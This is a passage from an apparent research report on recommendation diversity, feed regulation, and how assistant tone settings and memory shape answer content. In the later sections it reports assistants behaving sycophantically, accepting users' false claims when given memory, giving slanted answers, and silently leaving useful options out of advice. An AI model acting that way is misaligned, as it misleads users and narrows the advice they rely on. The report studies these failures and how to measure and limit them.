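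Real systems usually impose calibration by re-ranking. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, give the usual score for a list as:

score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is each genre's share of the user's history and q is its share of the list. A higher λ means more calibration, the reverse of its role in MMR. The sum is 0 when the shares match. It would be infinite for a list with no action films, so Steck mixes a little of p into q, commonly 1%. With natural logarithms, the sum is then 1.13 for ten romance films, 0.15 for nine romance films and one action film, and 0 for seven and three, so the first action film removes most of the penalty. The system typically takes the 100 items with the highest predicted relevance and builds the list one item at a time, adding whichever item gives the best score.

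Calibration restores interests that a ranking has crowded out, but it does not add new ones. Someone who has watched only romance will still get only romance, and Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that calibration can even reduce variety for such a user. It can also keep giving old interests a share of the list long after the user has lost them.

Among the 53 papers, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found only four user studies and one field test involving real users. In one study, 32 people rated recipe suggestions and liked calibrated and diversified lists significantly better than lists based purely on similarity. In another, with 500 people, calibration steered participants toward lesser-known, lower-budget films without lowering their opinion of the recommendations. Participants reported noticing a difference only when an explanation pointed it out. The field test matched the popularity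 of recommended items to each user's past choices, which promoted less popular items without reducing the click rate. These results suggest that modest changes do not put people off, but they do not show how large a change users would accept or what happens after more than a few weeks.

### Showing items the system is unsure about

Re-ranking relies on predictions that may be wrong, and a system learns little about items it rarely shows, as may have happened with the celebrity videos in Luo and colleagues' study. Exploration means showing users some items whose appeal is uncertain, to learn from their response.

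In the simplest method, the system recommends its best guess most of the time and a random item the rest of the time. Another method raises an item's score when the system's estimate for it is uncertain. Suppose a system has often recommended comedy podcasts to a user and estimates a 10% chance that the user will play one, or 12% at most. It estimates 6% for science podcasts, but it has rarely recommended them, so the true figure could be as high as 20%. A system that ranks by best guess recommends comedy, while one that ranks by the upper limit recommends science until it has more data.

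Spotify uses the random method on its home page, which mixes rows of music and podcasts. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that picks the mix for each visit using the person's history, device and time of day. In 1.5% of cases, the system picks a mix at random. When the engineers gave every possible mix an equal chance, the pages were often too far from what people wanted. Choosing random mixes close to the person's usual one worked better. This makes exploration less annoying but also less likely to find an interest far from anything the person has tried.

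Spotify compared the new system with one calibrated to each user's previous 90 days. The proportion of displayed podcast rows that led to a play rose by 36.6%, and total listening time rose by 1.28%. The company adopted the system in March 2025. The podcast figure can rise just because the system shows podcasts at better moments, so it isn't evidence that individual listeners heard a wider variety. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because the two systems differed in other ways.

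### Unfamiliar products on Taobao

Alibaba's shopping app Taobao uses language models to look for products outside a user's recent experience. Xi, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Bursting Filter Bubble*, describe the system, called SERAL, which works as follows:

1. A language model condenses the user's searches and purchases into a short profile and updates it every 15 days.
2. A smaller model, SerenGPT, reads the profile and the user's recent behavior and writes the title of a product that might pleasantly surprise them. The engineers trained it on examples that larger models and human annotators had judged.
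3. Search software finds real products that match the title. The system stores them for up to 24 hours, because SerenGPT is too slow to run while a page loads.
4. When the user opens the app, the system mixes the stored products with ordinary recommendations and raises their weight so that enough of them appear.

Xi and colleagues ran two comparisons on the app's home page. The comparison group in the first already had an earlier version with some features meant to increase serendipity, while the comparison group in the second had no such features.

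| Measure | Two weeks, against the earlier version | Four months, against no serendipity features |
|---|---|---|
| Serendipitous share of items shown | +5.7 points (18.33% to 24.03%) | +17.36 points |
| Clicks on serendipitous items | +29.56% | +819.9% |
| Purchases of serendipitous items | +27.6% | +969.6% |
| All purchases | −0.71% | +0.98% |
| Users who scrolled through more than 200 items | +0.14% | +3.04% |

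In the two-week test, the share of serendipitous items rose by 31% in relative terms, and clicks on them rose by almost as much. If users saw about the same number of items overall, the added serendipitous items attracted clicks about as often as the existing ones. This is good evidence that Taobao could show more unfamiliar products without boring people.

But an item counted as "serendipitous" in these tests if its category, brand or seller had not appeared in what the user was shown over the previous ten days on which they visited. This is a weak definition, since a plain white shirt from a new seller would qualify even if the user had bought dozens of white shirts. The evidence on satisfaction is also indirect. Xi and colleagues treat scrolling through more than 200 items as a sign of a better experience, but some people may scroll that far because they can't find what they want. They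 would have learned more from a short survey based on Binst and Smets's questionnaire.

The two tests had different comparison groups, and the longer one included several other features, so the change in total purchases from slightly negative to slightly positive does not show that serendipity increases purchases over time. SERAL also needs a lot of computing. It takes 2,400 GPU hours to generate recommendations for 1% of Taobao's daily visitors.

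### Broader results for narrow questions

People can narrow what they see through the questions they ask, even if a system has no data about them. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. For example, people who thought caffeine was unhealthy were more likely to search for its risks. In a study where people chose a food or drink they were unsure about, only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they believed.

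Leung and Urminsky then varied the answers people received. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects thinking. Half received an answer written to be as relevant and accurate as possible, and half received one that covered pros, cons and several perspectives. Both versions had the same 250-word limit. Beliefs about thinking in old age were about 0.4 standard deviations more positive among people who read the broader answer. The two groups rated their answers equally useful and relevant.

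Three studies with a purpose-built search engine had similar findings. In one, with 193 people, the engine alternated between results for the person's search term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Alternating the results also changed beliefs without significantly changing ratings of usefulness or relevance. A designer could use the same method in a feed by reserving every second place for a broader selection.

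Asking people to broaden their own searches was less effective. A second search did not weaken the link between what people believed before and after searching. In another study, Leung and Urminsky assigned people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, which produced a 1.67-point gap between the groups' beliefs. Asking people beforehand to imagine the opposite search nearly halved the gap, to 0.87, but broader results require no effort from the user.

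Equal ratings do not prove that people would keep using a broader service. The participants had been told to read the results, whereas someone at home can close the page. Broader answers also make little sense for some questions, such as when the Eiffel Tower opens. Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects on political topics where people resist changing their minds.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues on a copy of YouTube, people given more balanced recommendations chose fewer videos from their own side but barely changed their views on policy. The results suggest that designers of political news recommenders can use balanced recommendations to help people encounter opposing arguments, but are unlikely to change their minds within half an hour.

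Calibration may suit news less well than films. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that it could rank major, widely read stories lower because they don't fit a person's usual mix. Someone who reads only about sport would then be less likely to see news of an election, which would be a failure even under Helberger's liberal model if the news were urgent.

### Sliders and resets

With the methods described so far, the company decides how much variety users see. Some platforms let users adjust it. TikTok has sliders for how often broad topics, such as sport or travel, appear in the feed, and both TikTok and Instagram let users reset their recommendations.

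A topic slider keeps the rest of what the system has learned, so someone can ask for more science without losing recommendations in their own language. However, it works only for topics the company has listed, and it doesn't control viewpoint, so asking for more political videos may just bring more from the same side. A reset removes both accurate and mistaken guesses, and the system then starts learning again from the same person's clicks. A reset is most useful to someone whose circumstances have changed, such as a parent whose feed is still full of advice about newborns.

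### Feeds without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a more drastic option. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behavior. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several versions to make it easy to switch between them, and Article 25 bans designs that manipulate users' choices.

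Companies have met these duties in very different ways. The Finnish innovation fund Sitra, in *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, gave LinkedIn full marks for usability because users could switch to the most recent posts temporarily or permanently. In a March 2026 complaint, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that YouTube makes its non-profiled option counterintuitive and hard to reach.

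In the most important case so far, described in *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 over Facebook and Instagram. Both apps had a non-profiled feed, but it was hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever the user reopened them or moved to another section. On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that making users choose again each time causes "choice fatigue" and violates the DSA. The court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

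Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it made them by January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users kept the old design until at least mid-March. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on March 10 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. In August, Bits of Freedom reported in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders. The changes apply only in the Netherlands, and Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

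The ruling makes the non-profiled feed easier to choose but not more useful. Bits of Freedom had also complained that switching removed important functions from the apps, but the Court of Appeal did not consider this complaint because the group had not attached a specific demand to it. If a company makes the non-profiled feed worse, people may return to the profiled one for reasons unrelated to personalization.

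Turning off profiling removes helpful personalization along with the narrowing kind. A user who suspects that the feed is hiding one side of a political debate can stop that effect, but will also lose suggestions for an unusual hobby. In Spotify's podcast experiment, more people found something to play when the suggestions were personalized. For someone who wants more variety, a setting that changes λ in MMR would often be better, because it would reduce repetition while keeping the system's knowledge of their interests.

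### China and California

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users turn off personalized recommendations and select or delete the tags that describe their interests. A user could in principle delete a mistaken tag and keep the rest, instead of turning off personalization entirely. In November 2024, Chinese regulators began a campaign against "information cocoons", the Chinese term closest to filter bubbles, and told platforms to make their recommendations more varied.

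These rules make the company responsible for widening the range, so users do not have to find a setting. But the rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream" values. A feed could therefore score higher on topic diversity while still leaving out political views that the government dislikes.

California has focused on children and compulsive use. In August 2026, a judge declined to block the state's law on personalized feeds for minors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The judge called such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests, not free speech. The mirror comparison is an incomplete description of how feeds work, because Twitter's algorithm made some accounts more visible than others even among the accounts a user had chosen to follow.

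### Whether people use the controls

People say they want more variety when asked. In a study by Leung and Urminsky, 84% of 101 participants said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. This is weak evidence that they would use one, because saying yes took no effort and the button did not exist.

Figures on how often people use these controls are harder to find, even for regulators. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research that would cover, among other things, how often people switch to a non-profiled feed or change other recommendation settings. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control they have gained.

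Meta may already hold data that would help answer this. From January to March 2026, most Dutch users had a non-profiled feed option that was easy to find and stayed on, while about 4% still had the old design. Comparing how many people in each group switched to that feed, and how many were still using it a month later, would show how much the old design discouraged its use. The comparison would be fair only if the 4% resembled other users, which is uncertain because Meta attributed the delay to technical problems. A platform could avoid this problem by introducing the next such change to randomly chosen users first. It could also ask those who switched back whether they missed the personalized posts or the functions that disappeared.

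## What assistant makers let users adjust and what they hold fixed

Feed controls change which items appear. Assistants also have controls that are meant to change only how an answer sounds or looks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Adobe all offer such settings, but several also affect the answer's content. Memory, which works separately from the style settings, affects content more.

### Settings for tone and layout

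In December 2025, OpenAI began letting users set ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page for these settings, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, includes descriptions of less warmth and less enthusiasm that require answers to keep the same length and completeness. Those for more warmth and more enthusiasm have no such condition, although Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models made more errors.

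OpenAI illustrates every setting with a sample answer to the same request for tips on preparing for a job interview. Five tips recur: research the company, prepare examples, practice answers, bring questions and check the logistics.

| Setting | Tips in the "More" sample | Tips in the "Less" sample |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3 | 5 |
| Enthusiasm | 3 | 5 |
| Headers and lists | 5 | 5 |
| Emojis | 5 | 5 |

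The warm sample leaves out company research and logistics, even if "genuine curiosity about the team" counts as advice to bring questions. The enthusiastic sample leaves out practice and logistics. Both are about as long as the less warm and less enthusiastic versions, so the encouragement takes the place of tips. OpenAI may have written these samples by hand, and they don't show how ChatGPT behaves in use. But they suggest that a company can remove useful content when it adjusts tone, without noticing.

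ChatGPT users can also choose a personality besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI says that a personality only guides how ChatGPT communicates and does not change what it can do or its safety rules. If someone asks for an email or some code, ChatGPT is supposed to follow the request and not the personality. But OpenAI also tells users to expect trade-offs and likely outcomes from Friendly, and clear warnings about risks and gaps from Candid. Warnings and trade-offs are part of an answer's content, so someone who picks Efficient to save time may not realize that another personality would have warned them about more.

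The advice itself changes with the personality in some of OpenAI's samples. Asked for a quick tip before a big presentation, Efficient suggests repeating one core message, Professional gives a breathing exercise, and Candid suggests thinking about helping the audience instead of impressing it. Some of this variety would probably occur with a single personality, since the request has many good answers.

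Adobe draws a line between reasoning and presentation. In Adobe's *Customize AI responses*, updated in July 2026, users of its AI Assistant choose one of three reasoning modes: General, Fast Reasoning or Advanced. Three separate menus control how the assistant presents the answer:

- **Style** has Concise, Descriptive and Explanatory options.
- **Tone** can be Narrative, Empathetic, Direct or Business Formal.
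- **Format** offers paragraphs, bullets, a numbered list or a table.

Each of the three menus also has an automatic setting, and resetting them leaves the reasoning mode unchanged. Users can therefore easily see what they have changed. However, Adobe defines Style as the amount and type of detail, so a menu it classes as presentation also controls how much substance the user gets.

Anthropic is removing Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal preset styles and keeping Learning as a "skill", according to its *Styles are moving to skills*. Custom styles also become skills, which stay off until the user enables them. Users can give account-wide instructions in a text box, which Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* suggests using for preferred methods, common terms, typical situations and communication preferences. The box accepts free text, so users can enter both "keep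 it short" and "I prefer low-risk approaches", and nothing about the box limits the second to style.

Anthropic offers a third kind of setting, output styles, in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Output styles* says they "change how Claude responds, not what Claude knows". They can set Claude's role, tone and format, and users who write their own can choose whether to keep the built-in instructions for software engineering. A model's answers can change a great deal while its knowledge stays the same, as when an assistant leaves the share fund out of an answer even though it has information about share funds.

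### Which rules personal data may override

OpenAI also has written rules for what its models should do whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document that contains them its formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 27, 2025, sorts instructions into five levels of authority:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
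2. System rules, which only OpenAI can change.
3. Developer instructions, from companies that build on OpenAI's models.
4. User instructions, together with default rules that a user or developer can override explicitly.
5. Guidelines, which context can override without anyone asking.

The difference between the last two levels matters most for personalization. OpenAI lists a user's history among the things that can override a guideline, while overriding a user-level default takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI also says that personalization in ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products should never override principles above the guideline level.

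Taken literally, that last statement conflicts with other parts of the document. The objectivity rule has user-level authority, which OpenAI says lets users customize answers to match their preferred viewpoints. The most sensible reading is that users can ask for one-sided answers, but ChatGPT should not infer such a request from what it knows about them. Under that reading, a user whose past chats reveal conservative opinions should get the same balanced answer as anyone else, unless they ask for conservative arguments by writing something like "argue from a conservative position."

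OpenAI has since updated the document. The company's *Model Release Notes* describe a December 2025 update about teenagers and an August 2026 update that, among other changes, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Neither summary mentions a change to the rules on personalization. The clarification about premises deals with a weakness that Le Jeune and colleagues found in models told to be brief.

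### Facts, viewpoints and options

The Model Spec protects facts most clearly. Under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", OpenAI tells its models that the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. If the user states an opinion, the model may acknowledge it or empathize, but should not change its own stance just to agree. This is close to Kelley and Riedl's ideal of adapting emotionally while staying accurate. The document does not specify whether the rule also covers opinions that the model finds in memory, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since the facts don't depend on when the model learned the user's opinion.

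Viewpoints also have fairly strong protection. On questions with several reasonable answers, models should describe the significant views, give the strongest arguments for each, and give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. This standard is closer to Helberger's participatory model than to the deliberative one. Another rule forbids models from steering users toward their own agenda, including by leaving out viewpoints. That rule would not obviously apply to a model that leaves out a viewpoint because it expects the user to dislike it, since pleasing the user is not an agenda in the usual sense.

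The protection also depends on which product a person uses. OpenAI generally allows other companies to make its models argue one side. In one of its examples, a developer tells the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this. In ChatGPT itself, the assistant must avoid letting third parties introduce biases or omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions.

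The range of options in everyday advice has the least protection. OpenAI's rule against lying covers "lying by omission", which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A list of five savings options, presented as complete, arguably does this if a sixth, such as a share fund, would have suited the user. But if the model drops the fund because a stored note makes it look unsuitable, it is unclear whether the omission is deliberate. The rule on viewpoints does not help much either, because it covers perspectives and a share fund is a product.

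| Rule in the Model Spec | What it protects | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't be sycophantic | Facts and the model's stance | An explicit instruction |
| Do not lie | Facts, and some deliberate omissions | An explicit instruction |
| Assume an objective point of view | Viewpoints on contested questions | An explicit instruction |
| Uphold fairness | Equal treatment of demographic groups | Nothing in a conversation |
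| State assumptions and ask clarifying questions | The user's chance to correct a wrong guess | An instruction, context or the user's history |
| No specific rule | The range of options in advice | – |

The fairness rule is the most useful of these for advice. When helping with decisions, models should not show preference based on demographic details unless the law or the context requires it. OpenAI gives age restrictions as an example of an exception, so an assistant could leave out a savings account that the user is too old to open. The rule would forbid steering women away from better-paid work, as models did in Wang and colleagues' tests. It does not cover the share fund, which is left out because of something the user once complained about rather than a demographic detail.

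The rule on stating assumptions is only a guideline, so a user's history can override it. This often saves effort. An assistant that knows someone is self-employed doesn't need to ask before answering a question about pensions. But if that person has since taken a job, a line such as "I've assumed you are still self-employed" would let them catch the mistake. Raising this guideline to the user level, at least for answers that leave options out, would protect the range of advice without forbidding useful omissions.

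These rules are goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow them. Wang and colleagues, as well as Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, got slanted answers from OpenAI's models. Those answers fit poorly with the rules on stance and viewpoints, since nobody had asked for one-sided answers. The loss of useful options breaks a specific rule only when it depends on users' demographics.

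### Why companies want assistants to remember

The companies' main argument for personalization is that repeating oneself wastes time. OpenAI Academy's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) tells workers that custom instructions about tone, detail and areas of focus reduce editing and back-and-forth. Memory also saves users from repeating things they never wrote down as instructions. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, says users should not have to introduce themselves from scratch in each chat.

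ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes saved during conversations. OpenAI concedes that these notes became outdated and that using them could feel like talking to someone who forgot everything they hadn't written down. In April 2025 it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats. The 2026 version combines information from many conversations and revises it as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went, so when they later ask for takeout, ChatGPT suggests restaurants near home.

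In OpenAI's best example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT explains the kinds of equipment involved, lists several brands and leaves the user to check which parts fit together. With memory, it has a record of the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash. It recommends a specific part and warns that probably no single one will work with both flashes, which a general answer could not have done. This personalization saves the user effort and leaves out brands that don't fit, as long as the stored equipment list is right.

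The second example is harder to classify. A user who likes wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. The two answers differ in substance throughout:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife parks | None | Bird Paradise, River Wonders and Night Safari |
| Sentosa, a beach resort area | An option for day 3 | "Skip", unless the user wants a beach |
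| Hawker centers, where many stalls share seating | Recommended repeatedly | Worth visiting, but best off-peak |
| National Gallery and the Kampong Glam district | Suggested | Not mentioned |
| Areas to stay in | Four, with reasons | None |

Memory widens the range here by adding three parks that were not in the general answer. ChatGPT also names some places it would skip and explains why, so a user who wants a beach after all can still see that there is one, much as with the dimmed links in Brusilovsky's review. But it leaves out other suggestions without comment. OpenAI criticizes the general answer for not helping with hotel booking, yet only that answer suggests where to stay.

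Chance explains some of these differences, as it would for any two single answers, and OpenAI chose the examples to promote the feature. OpenAI's tests of memory measure whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. They don't measure whether an answer left out something the user would have wanted, so a system could improve on all three while narrowing its advice.

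### What ChatGPT has stored about people

The best evidence on what ChatGPT stores comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It studied 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their records under EU data protection law and shared them with the researchers. The records of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory updates. The researchers searched the message just before each update for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". Only 84 updates, or 4%, followed a request, and ChatGPT initiated the rest.

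A word search can miss requests, especially those in languages it doesn't cover. Dash and colleagues list only English trigger words, while 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But a second study suggests that their result does not depend on this. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined the records of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still classed more than 95% of memory updates as automatic.

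Automatic saving spares people the work of deciding what an assistant should know, so it is not a fault in itself. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. But the figures mean that most people have not chosen, item by item, the data that later shapes the answers they get.

Dash and colleagues also used a language model to sort the memories by content. About 52% held psychological information, and 73% of those recorded desires (preferences, wishes and goals), so around 38% of all memories (0.52 × 0.73) describe something the user wants. An assistant can use such notes to choose which options to mention. The category includes both wishes for short answers and wishes to avoid risk, so we can't tell from the study how many of the memories concern style.

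The abstract reports that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said. This figure measures how far the words in a memory overlap with the user's history, which included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written, so it is weaker evidence of grounding than it seems. When the researchers compared memories only with the message that triggered them, the overlap was 47%. A judge model gave more informative ratings, classifying 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the 9% probably came from uploaded files that the judge could not see.

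Other memories were guesses. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, though the user may have been looking for a present for someone else. That mistake would do little harm, but Zaman and Hoque found that memory also recorded temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. If an assistant records a month of back pain as a chronic condition, its advice about jobs, travel or exercise could leave out physically demanding options for years.

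Both teams collected their data before the June 2026 system, which OpenAI designed to rely even less on requests. Its regular revisions may remove some outdated notes but would not necessarily correct a note that was wrong from the start.

### Choosing a tone while memory stays on

A user who has changed only ChatGPT's tone may still get answers that differ in content from other users' answers. OpenAI says that the tone settings work alongside saved memories and custom instructions. When the setting for past chats is on, OpenAI may also add relevant information from those chats to a new conversation, so the model receives personal details along with the question and the chosen tone. A saved preference for serious answers can override the personality the user picked.

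Suppose the person with the savings question chooses Efficient and turns warmth down. Months earlier they complained about losing money on shares, and ChatGPT stored a note that they prefer safe investments. They now get a short, neutral answer with five options. They can attribute anything that seems missing to their request for short answers, so they have no reason to suspect the note. The style setting may also remove content by itself, as the experiments on tone and length found, which makes the cause even harder to identify.

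ChatGPT has several controls over memory, and each does something different:

- **The memory summary** shows the highlights of what ChatGPT knows. Users can correct it, and can say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when.
- **Sources**, described in Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, show which information ChatGPT used to personalize an answer. Users can edit or delete it.
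- **Switches** turn off saved memories or the use of past chats. OpenAI schedules what it learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days after the user turns that setting off, but switching off saved memories does not delete them.
- **Temporary chats** can run with or without personalization. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user has to choose before sending the first message.

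Sources are probably the most useful of these for spotting a wrong note, because they appear with the answer that used the note. The user in the example could see the note about safe investments and delete it. But sources show only what went into an answer, so the user would not learn from them that the list would have included a share fund without the note.

To delete a fact completely, OpenAI tells users to remove the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. If they miss one of these, the fact may influence answers again.

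An unpersonalized temporary chat is the closest thing users have to a baseline. Someone who suspects that memory is narrowing their advice can ask the same question there and compare the answers, preferably more than once, since answers vary by chance. Few people are likely to do this for ordinary questions.

These controls determine what ChatGPT remembers, which topics it raises, and whether it uses memory at all, but they don't let users limit memory's effect to the style of an answer. A user can get close by turning off both kinds of memory and setting the tone, personality and layout by hand. ChatGPT then adapts only to what the user has chosen, but the user has to repeat details, such as what camera they have, every time. They could instead leave memory on and instruct ChatGPT to use it only for tone and length. The stored facts would still be in the model's context, though, and models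 often fail to ignore irrelevant preferences.

Adobe's separate menus would be a reasonable starting point for a better control. An assistant could let users decide whether each kind of stored information may affect its wording, the options it chooses, or both. The camera owner could let information about equipment affect recommendations but let past complaints about shares affect only tone. Some notes would be hard to assign. For example, a user might want the assistant to consider "gets anxious about money and wants simple answers" when choosing its words but not when choosing which investments to mention.

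## Technical methods for limiting what personal data changes

If a user wants a stored note about money worries to affect an assistant's wording but not its choice of investments, the system has to enforce that limit. Developers can reduce the data before the model receives it, filter what the assistant retrieves from memory, or tell the model to use personal data sparingly. They can also correct the model's internal calculations or keep user data out of the first draft. Most tests of these methods measure accuracy or unwanted personal references, though Wang and colleagues also counted how many useful options the answers kept.

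### Passing on only a style instruction

The strictest approach keeps personal data away from the model that writes the answer. Spohn and colleagues tested a version called routing, which works in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads the user's past prompts.
2. It picks one of ten traits, such as "persuasive" or "casual", and predicts whether the user wants more or less of it.
3. Software turns the prediction into an instruction, such as "be persuasive", and gives it to the writing model along with the question.

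In the savings example, the complaint about shares could affect the answer only by changing which instruction the classifier picks. With ten traits and two directions, there are only 20 possible instructions, so a developer could generate all 20 versions of an answer and check whether each one mentions the share fund. A developer could not check every version this way if the system used free-text notes, because the notes could contain anything.

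It is hard to test whether such a system has learned a user's taste, because judge models give high ratings to answers that merely sound personal. When Spohn and colleagues told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no user data, a judge's rating for personalization rose from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10.

They got around this by assigning preferences at random. In one run, people who write enthusiastically might prefer persuasive answers, and in another they might prefer the opposite. An answer's score is:

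score = sum over all traits of (user's preference for the trait × how strongly the answer shows it)

Suppose a judge rates a generic answer 7 for persuasiveness. The answer scores +7 in runs where the user's preference is +1 and −7 in runs where it is −1. Both are equally likely, so the average is 0. This holds even if the judge overrates every answer for persuasiveness, because the extra points are added in half the runs and subtracted in the other half. The proof requires only that the random preferences average zero and do not depend on the user, the question or the answer. A model can then average above zero only by learning from the user's history which preferences apply in each run.

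Routing passed this test, though not by a wide margin. With Qwen-3.5-27B, about 64% of users whose scores differed got a better-scoring answer, a ratio of 1.79 better answers for every worse one. The ratio was 2.88 when the researchers supplied each user's true preference, so the classifier's wrong guesses account for much of the shortfall. Giving the classifier four prompts per user instead of two raised the ratio to 2.21. The users were simulated and their preferences were arbitrary, so these figures measure how well the system infers a style, not how much effort it saves.

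Some of the ten traits, such as "persuasive", "acknowledges uncertainty" and "presents multiple perspectives", affect the substance of an answer, not just its presentation. If the classifier predicts that someone dislikes multiple perspectives, the system directly instructs the model to narrow its answer by avoiding them. To protect substance, a developer would have to remove such traits and test the effects of the rest.

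Restricting the data did not protect accuracy either. Two other methods, which gave the model examples or summaries of what similar users preferred, lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by 0.042 and 0.064. Routing lowered it by more, even though the writing model never received the user's history, so the style instruction itself must have caused the loss. The other two methods matched users' preferences much less well, so any instruction strong enough to change the style noticeably may also reduce accuracy.

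### Deciding when to use memory

Routing discards useful facts, such as which camera someone owns or which country's law applies to them. An assistant that keeps these facts has to determine when they are relevant. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested how well memory systems do this, using 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. They looked for three kinds of over-personalization:

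- **Irrelevance** means bringing up personal details that the question does not call for. For example, an answer to a software engineer about entertaining a six-year-old nephew should not turn to algorithms.
- **Sycophancy** means accepting a user's false claim, taking their side in a moral question regardless of the circumstances, or confirming a past conversation that never happened.
- **Repetition** means giving nearly the same answer to different questions by returning to the same preference.

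Across six models and five memory systems, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop is automatic, because a model without memory has no personal details to bring up and so scores close to 100 on irrelevance. The drop in resistance to false claims is harder to dismiss, with GPT-4o-mini's score falling from 81 without memory to between 36 and 44 with it.

Of the three measures, repetition comes closest to measuring range. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between a model's answers to related questions, so a lower score means more repetition. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 67 without memory to 28 with one memory system and 55 with another. But the score can miss narrowing, because two very different answers about money could both leave out the share fund.

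Hu and colleagues traced the problem partly to memory systems that returned stored entries unrelated to the question. The models then gave those entries too much weight. Attention, which determines how much each earlier word affects the next one, was more than twice as high for retrieved memories as for the question, even after adjusting for length. Retrieving only close matches would not solve this, because some misleading memories closely resemble the question.

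Hu and colleagues tried five remedies that filter or condense memories, or revise the answer afterwards. With GPT-4o-mini, the more effective ones raised the OP-Bench score by up to 20.0% but lowered the score on LoCoMo, which tests whether an assistant can recall and use what a person told it, by up to 8.5%. The remedies that left LoCoMo scores stable improved the OP-Bench score by at most 6.7%. Hu and colleagues also propose a filter, Self-ReCheck, and report that it cuts over-personalization by 29% while largely preserving useful personalization. They left Self-ReCheck out of their main comparison, where they concluded that none of the methods compared achieves both.

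The effect of memory also depends on the model. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 simulated users created from more than a million real social media interactions. Five of its tasks test whether an assistant limits its use of personal data. The assistant should answer general questions without bringing in the user's preferences unnecessarily, avoid mentioning sensitive events, respect requests to leave a topic alone, and stop returning to one interest in a feed or in a chat.

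Jiang and colleagues gave each model either a user's full history or a short memory that the model had written from it. On the first three tasks, the short memory lowered GPT-5.5's score from 75.4% to 71.0% but raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's from 57.0% to 69.9%. The researchers conclude that models treat the same stored facts differently. Their results suggest that the way a memory is written also matters, because both models did better with memories written by GPT-5.5 than with those written by Gemini. The size of that effect is unclear because the paper's text and its summary of the experiment give different figures.

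In the feed task, an assistant had to move on to new topics after recommending the same interest several times. The short memory raised both models' scores, GPT-5.5's from 76.0% to 84.7% and Gemini's from 67.3% to 78.0%. But in MemBubble, short memories made answers less varied, while the full history barely affected them. The two tests measure different things, but together they show that a developer cannot assume either format is safer.

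A system that decides when to use a memory also has to detect when that memory is out of date. When GPT-5.5 used memory it had written itself, it relied on an outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. With Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves separate dated facts, the rate was 51.4%. An assistant with this problem could keep leaving out the employees' pension plan long after a self-employed user had taken a job.

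### Asking the model to reflect first

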